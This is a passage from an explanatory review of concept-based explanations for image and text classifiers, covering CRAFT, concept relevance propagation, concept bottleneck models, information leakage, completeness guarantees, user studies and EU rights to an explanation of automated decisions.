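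Scores for single images can explain mistakes that class averages hide. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) identified the most important concept for each image that a network classified as a lemon. For about 90% of lemon pictures, this concept was the texture of the peel. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of the same texture, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

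Removing one concept at a time can miss interactions between concepts. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues multiply all the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measure the variance of the score. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are held fixed, and it includes the concept's interactions with others. For the zebra photograph, the index of stripes is about 0.99 under head A and 0.02 under head B. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

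All these methods change a coefficient rather than the picture. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, in a data set where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector found for "cat" may be close to the one for "white", which would make the classifier appear to use "cat". The causal concept effect avoids this by comparing the average output for pictures that differ only in whether the concept is present. Replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change this classifier's output. But such pairs of pictures are difficult to produce, as Klotz and colleagues' imperfect edits showed.

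### Where in the image is the concept?

A contribution measures how much a concept matters, but not which part of the picture it comes from. Ordinary saliency maps highlight the places that matter without showing what the network recognised there. CRAFT combines the two by making saliency maps for a concept's coefficient instead of the class score. This requires knowing how the coefficient changes with each pixel. CRAFT finds the coefficient by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula for it. However, the conditions that the solution must satisfy determine how it shifts when the activation changes slightly, and ordinary backpropagation traces that shift to the pixels.

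Fel and colleagues used these maps to examine why a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were ones they labelled "dirt", located on the ground, and "ski pants", on the astronaut's legs. They suggest that the network had learned from pictures of people in ski clothes shovelling snow. This is plausible, but the example doesn't include a test with the trousers edited out.

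One experiment tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means that people did only as well as others who had seen no explanations. When the task was telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.38 without its maps and 1.34 for the best ordinary heatmap. On fossil leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heatmap, 1.15 to 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method scored above 1.

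A concept may be active in one part of an image but depend on another. For several animals, one of the three most important DINOv2 concepts was active nearly everywhere except on the animal, yet it disappeared when Fel and colleagues masked the animal. A map of the concept's activity would suggest that the classifier relied on the background, even though the concept depended on the animal. Fel and colleagues call such concepts "Elsewhere" because they seem to encode that the object is present in another part of the image.

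Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) traces a concept's contribution from the decision back to the pixels. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) based CRP on a method that passes the class score backwards through the network. At each layer, that method divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied. CRP treats each channel of a layer as a concept. To explain one channel, it sets the shares of the other channels in that layer to zero and passes the remaining share back to the pixels.

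For head A, for example, CRP would keep the 0.80 from stripes, discard the 0.06 from grass and spread the 0.80 over the picture. If stripes were a single channel just before the head, head B would give a map with the same pattern, but its values would add up to only 0.08. The map therefore shows where in the picture the concept comes from and, through its total, how much the head uses it.

In a picture of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP separated this into a "red spot" concept and a "black eyes" concept, and also showed that the dotted texture of the body was the most relevant feature. Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by looking at the images in which it contributed most to a class, rather than the images that activate it most, which they found don't always show how the network uses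 it.

The method also works on data other than images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA as input, to find which bases affect the output for a cell type through one unit. But a channel may respond to several unrelated things, and its map then mixes them. *Less is More* (2024) argues that CRP's explanations are far too complex for people to take in, and that Schrouff and colleagues' method can't show where a concept lies in the image.

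### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach is to build a network that bases its decisions on concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and its head receives only those predictions. If the head is linear, each concept's contribution is its prediction multiplied by a weight, and there is no reconstruction error to account for. People can also correct a wrong prediction and see whether the decision changes.

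Early concept bottleneck models needed training images labelled with every concept. Later ones often asked a language model to suggest the concepts, but these can be useless for the task, such as "warm to the touch" for a collection of skin images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead take the concepts from an existing network. They train an SAE on its activations and have GPT-4.1 name each entry, using ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept. They use these labels to train a new layer that predicts the concepts, and follow it with a linear head with few non-zero weights. They train a new layer rather than use the SAE entries directly because the names may be wrong.

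To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. The table gives accuracy when this count averages five.

| Data set | Original network | Bottleneck with discovered concepts | Best other bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
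| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Accuracy therefore falls by between three and seven percentage points. The strongest competitor on the first two data sets required too much computation to run on ImageNet, which may make the last comparison look better than it should.

In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer, which shows that the decision depended on it. This doesn't show why the model detected the nests, since the layers that predict the concepts are as opaque as before. A concept prediction can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which is called leakage. The explanation applies to the new model, which may reach the same answer as the original network for different reasons.

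*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts the SAE inside the network, so that later layers receive only its reconstruction. For any input, each layer acts like a matrix with no added constant. The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to a concept's total activation, whichever layer the concept comes from. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score. However, the matrices depend on the input, so removing yellow could also change other concepts' contributions, and the score might fall by more or less than 4.3%.

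### What do completeness guarantees promise?

A set of concepts can include several that matter and still omit the main one. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that tests for this by measuring how much of a model's accuracy is recoverable from the concepts alone:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

If a model is right 90% of the time, a classifier that sees only the concepts is right 70% of the time, and chance is 10%, completeness is 0.75. This score measures all the concepts together. Suppose ten independent features are each present half of the time, and a model answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Any nine of the features have a completeness of 0, because a classifier that can't see the tenth can only guess, while all ten have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues also describe, divides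 completeness among the concepts by averaging how much each one adds to every possible subset of the others. In this example, each feature would get 0.1.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect completeness with reconstruction error. They prove that

error in the score ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the head can amplify a change in its input, and both errors are root mean squares over a distribution of inputs. For the head with q = (0, 4, −3), L is the length of q, which is 5. The reconstruction error in that example has length 0.1, so the score can be off by at most 0.5, which is exactly what happened.

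If the decoder and the head are both linear, apart from added constants, the concept contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score of the rebuilt activation. This sum differs from the original score only by the error that the inequality bounds. This holds for class scores but generally not for probabilities, because converting scores to probabilities is not linear. Other heads introduce an additional error, which Kůr and colleagues can bound only if the head's gradient doesn't change too quickly.

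They tested the guarantees on a ResNet-50 with five extraction methods and 5 to 50 concepts. The actual error in the scores was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. With a nonlinear decoder, the limit on the total error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too loose to be of much practical use. The guarantees also concern averages, so the error on a single photograph can be large even when the average error is low. To explain one photograph, it is better to compare its original and rebuilt scores directly.

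Kůr and colleagues point out that completeness, like low reconstruction error, doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. It also can't determine which of several exact explanations to prefer. In another dictionary, the zebra photograph's activation could be 0.6 of "stripes with grass" plus 0.2 of "stripes alone", where the first vector is the sum of the original two. Under head A, these would contribute 0.66 and 0.20, which still add up to 0.86. Removing "stripes alone" would leave the answer unchanged, but removing "stripes" from the original dictionary reverses it.

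## Why can a concept explanation of one decision mislead?

An explanation can name a concept that the model encodes, calculate its contribution correctly, and still mislead readers about why the model made a particular decision. Some explanations mislead because they apply a general finding to a single case, others because their concept vectors or scores don't match their names.

### Class scores and single cases

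Suppose stripes have a TCAV score of 0.9 for "zebra", computed over 100 pictures of zebras. A small step along the stripes vector then raises the zebra score for 90 of the pictures and lowers it or leaves it unchanged for the other ten. The 0.9 would therefore mislead someone who wants to know why the model recognised one of those ten zebras. Even for the other 90, the TCAV score gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, so the model might have recognised most of them without stripes.

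People are most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks wrong, and the class score is even less useful then. TCAV computes that score from pictures that really belong to the class, so a horse that the model mistook for a zebra isn't among the 100. One can instead compute the effect for the individual picture, as Schrouff and colleagues did, but this works only if the vector represents stripes.

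### The examples that define a concept

A concept explanation depends on the probe data set, the collection of labelled images that defines the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with about 19,700 images from the ADE20k collection and once with about 10,100 from Pascal. When they fitted a regression from the concept labels to the classifier's outputs, the main concepts for hockey arenas were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. A second method, Network Dissection, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. One unit was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

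For TCAV, they compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, although the vectors generally detected their concepts well. This is possible because many vectors can separate the same examples. If striped pictures have the activation (1, 1) and plain ones (−1, −1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. For a head that computes a₁ − a₂, the sensitivity to stripes is 1 with the first vector and −1 with the second, so a concept's measured effect can change sign even when both vectors detect the concept equally well.

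Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe data set that resembles the model's training data, but they acknowledge that few collections have the necessary labels.

They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they explain. They measured this by average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained the class "bathroom" (43%) by the concepts toilet (40%), shower (19%), countertop (13%), bathtub (11%) and screen door (10%). A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs is unlikely to identify a bathroom by first detecting the bathtub.

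A network can combine several unreliable signs, which weakens this argument. If three independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. The comparison also favoured the classes, because the scene classifier had trained on them directly, while the concepts were detected with only a linear classifier on another network's fixed features. Still, an explanation that relies on detecting such concepts will often be wrong about which of them a picture contains.

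### Entangled concepts and disagreeing layers

A vector can also pick up a second concept along with the intended one. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this with artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on data where colour and shape were independent, and another on data where only triangles could be red. They then examined the class "striped triangles", for which colour should not matter. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores in several layers, while in the second, red also had high scores.

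The vectors for red and triangle in the second network pointed in partly the same direction. Suppose a network encodes redness and triangularity as two numbers, and the vector for red is (0.8, 0.6). A head that uses only the second number, triangularity, then has a sensitivity of 0.6 to "red" for every picture, so its TCAV score for red is 1.0.

Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But red was a reliable sign of a triangle in these data, so the network could still have used it as extra evidence while recognising the other triangles by shape. A picture of a red striped square would be a better test.

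The results also depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50, the vectors for stripes detected striped pictures with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet the TCAV scores indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer and have no effect in earlier layers. To measure such disagreement, Nicolson and colleagues computed |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers in which a concept's score exceeded that of random vectors. This measure is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.87 for the ResNet-50, but was 0.5 or less for 14% of the combinations of concept and class, which means that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest.

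Some disagreement between layers is expected, because a given change to one layer's activations usually has no fixed equivalent in the next layer. If the next layer computes max(a, 0), adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0.

A flawed concept explanation can look convincing. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and computed vectors for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and fitted medical knowledge, with irregular features favouring "malignant". But the vectors detected their concepts with only 50–65% accuracy when the contrasting images were random. Using images that lacked the concept raised this to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures".

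The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the clinical concepts. They recommend that anyone using concept vectors compute them in several layers and check whether the similarities between them make sense before interpreting any score.

### Information that the concept names don't cover

A bottleneck model's concept scores don't depend on vectors found after training, but they are prone to leakage, meaning they carry information their names don't cover. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and one of its concepts is "high-grade tumour". If the score is 0.8 for high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.7 for those that haven't, a doctor would read both as "high grade", but the head, which turns the scores into a recommendation, can use the difference.

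In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to show that correcting such a score is unsafe, because a doctor who sets the score to 1 also changes the hidden signal about the spread. They define leakage as information that a concept score carries about the task or other concepts, beyond what the true concept labels carry.

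Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that even irrelevant concepts can leak information about the answer. They trained one network to output whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then used these two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels were always "no", and predictions based on them would be right only 50% of the time. The second network was right 69% of the time. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even a low score for "4" gives information about which digit it is.

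Training the concepts and the head together can leak far more information. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent features were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured the probability that the model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Someone who knew only the true values of those two features could reach at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have encoded the third feature.

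Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes most of the scores' capacity to carry hidden information. Parisini and colleagues consider models with such scores free of leakage if the concepts and the head are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about the data.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. One of its bird classifiers had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. Its training loss included an extra term for the classification error when all the named concepts were set to their true values. This term encourages the head to use the named concepts properly and to use the unnamed activations only for what those concepts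 leave out. The classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. For each species, its five activations with the largest weights included on average 4.3 of the restricted model's top five concepts. Two training runs of the restricted model shared on average 4.5 of their top five.

The named concepts thus kept their role in the head, but they may not account for a particular decision. For at least a quarter of the birds, the larger model was right and the restricted one was wrong, presumably because of the unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This seems wrong for a head that receives only yes-or-no concepts, since they completely determine its prediction, even if it is a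 poor one.

With a linear head, an explanation can at least report the total contribution of the unnamed activations. It can't separately report the contribution of extra information inside the concept scores. This leakage tends to increase when a model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out.

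### Are near neighbours reasons?

An explanation can show similar examples instead of naming concepts, but two inputs may be close because of something the head doesn't use. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how dangerously close a person is to a railway track, and the second describes the background. The head outputs "dangerous" if the first number is positive. It then classes a picture at (0.1, 5) as dangerous and a neighbour at (−0.1, 5) as safe, though they are only 0.2 apart. It also classes a picture at (0.5, 3) as dangerous, for the same reason as the first, though that picture is about ten times as far away. The comparison of CLIP with its fine-tuned version on maples found a similarly loose connection between neighbourhoods and decisions.

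In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people notice when such examples share an irrelevant feature. They showed 59 participants pictures of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. To explain the verdict, they added five pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Participants then rated the AI from 0 to 100.

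| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures matched the original | Average rating when only two or three matched |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

If all five examples share the original's background, the AI may be relying on that background, so participants should have lowered their ratings. They didn't, even though an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could be a bad sign. Only five people rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same. All the pictures came from one testing site, so the repeated background may have been easy to overlook.

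To find out whether a real model relies on the background, a researcher can change it and check whether the decision changes.

### Do explanations help people judge single decisions?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In one study, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they told two species of sparrow apart. Everyone judged ten cases, eight of which the model got right. One group worked without the model, and a second saw the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could also change these concepts and see the model's new answer.

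| Task | Alone | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Always copying the model would have given 80% accuracy, and people who saw concepts did only two or three points better. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups with support.

Explanations matter most when the model is wrong. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The concepts gave no such benefit with the sparrows. The published averages imply that, on sparrows the model got wrong, people working alone were right roughly 70% of the time, and people who saw the concepts only about half the time. This difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that concepts can make a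 wrong answer more convincing.

People who could edit the concepts did so sensibly. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they hadn't. With the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation, editing made no difference. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This may be because the people who edited concepts were more motivated, though leaving out the others made no difference for the emails.

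Some explanations use hundreds of concepts rather than six. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present in a picture, then chose which of four classes the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts, then made the same choice.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Class predicted correctly | Median time per picture |
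|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the predicted class from the concepts that people had marked. They also asked participants to weigh an explanation's length against how often it matched the model. Of the participants, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend no more than 32. This limit reflects preference more than ability, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody did the prediction task with 64. The researchers used only pictures for which the explanation agreed with the model, so the study doesn't show what happens when an explanation is wrong.

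*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports higher figures for text. With concepts from its method, people correctly inferred a classifier's output for 98% of beer reviews and 87% of news articles, compared with 83% and 78% for an older method. But the explanations were of the same outputs people had to infer, so they may have revealed the answers. Bad explanations can be worse than none. In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted a classifier's decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

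Because studies with people are expensive, *ConSim* (2025) used language models instead of people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can predict a classifier's answers largely without using the explanations. They chose texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so always giving the correct answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several data sets, language models matched it more than 70% of the time from the task description and class names alone. The language models seem to make many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

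Explanations added little when the language models could see the class names. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 71.2%. Replacing the class names with codes forced the models to use the explanations, but the highest score then went to an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, because it revealed what each code stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in future tests and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

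### What can a person affected by a decision demand?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that EU data protection law entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their personal data to the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

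Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

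It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 falls under it. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't apply to it directly, but the postponed sections contain the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

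A concept explanation could give the main factors in a decision and an estimate of what would have changed it. Suppose a credit model with a linear head starts at 0.4, adds 0.4 for stable income, subtracts 0.2 for missed payments and subtracts 0.2 for unnamed activations. The total is 0.4, below the 0.5 the company requires for acceptance. The company could tell the customer that the score would have been 0.6 without the missed payments. But the starting value and the named concepts alone also add up to 0.6, which is enough for acceptance. An explanation that left out the unnamed activations would therefore not describe how the company reached its decision.

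The same problem arises if the company extracts the concepts afterwards with a dictionary and leaves out the contribution of the reconstruction error. Changing a concept score also differs from changing the customer's data, because missed payments might affect several concepts at once. The company should therefore run the whole model again on the altered data. It can do this without concepts if the model's inputs already have names, such as income and age. Concepts are more useful when the input is free text or video, for example in a job application.

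The activations can't show whether the customer's data were correct or whether an employee reviewed the score, so the company would have to explain these parts of the procedure separately. It would also have to justify treating missed payments as a reason to refuse a contract, since their contribution to the score shows only that the model used them.
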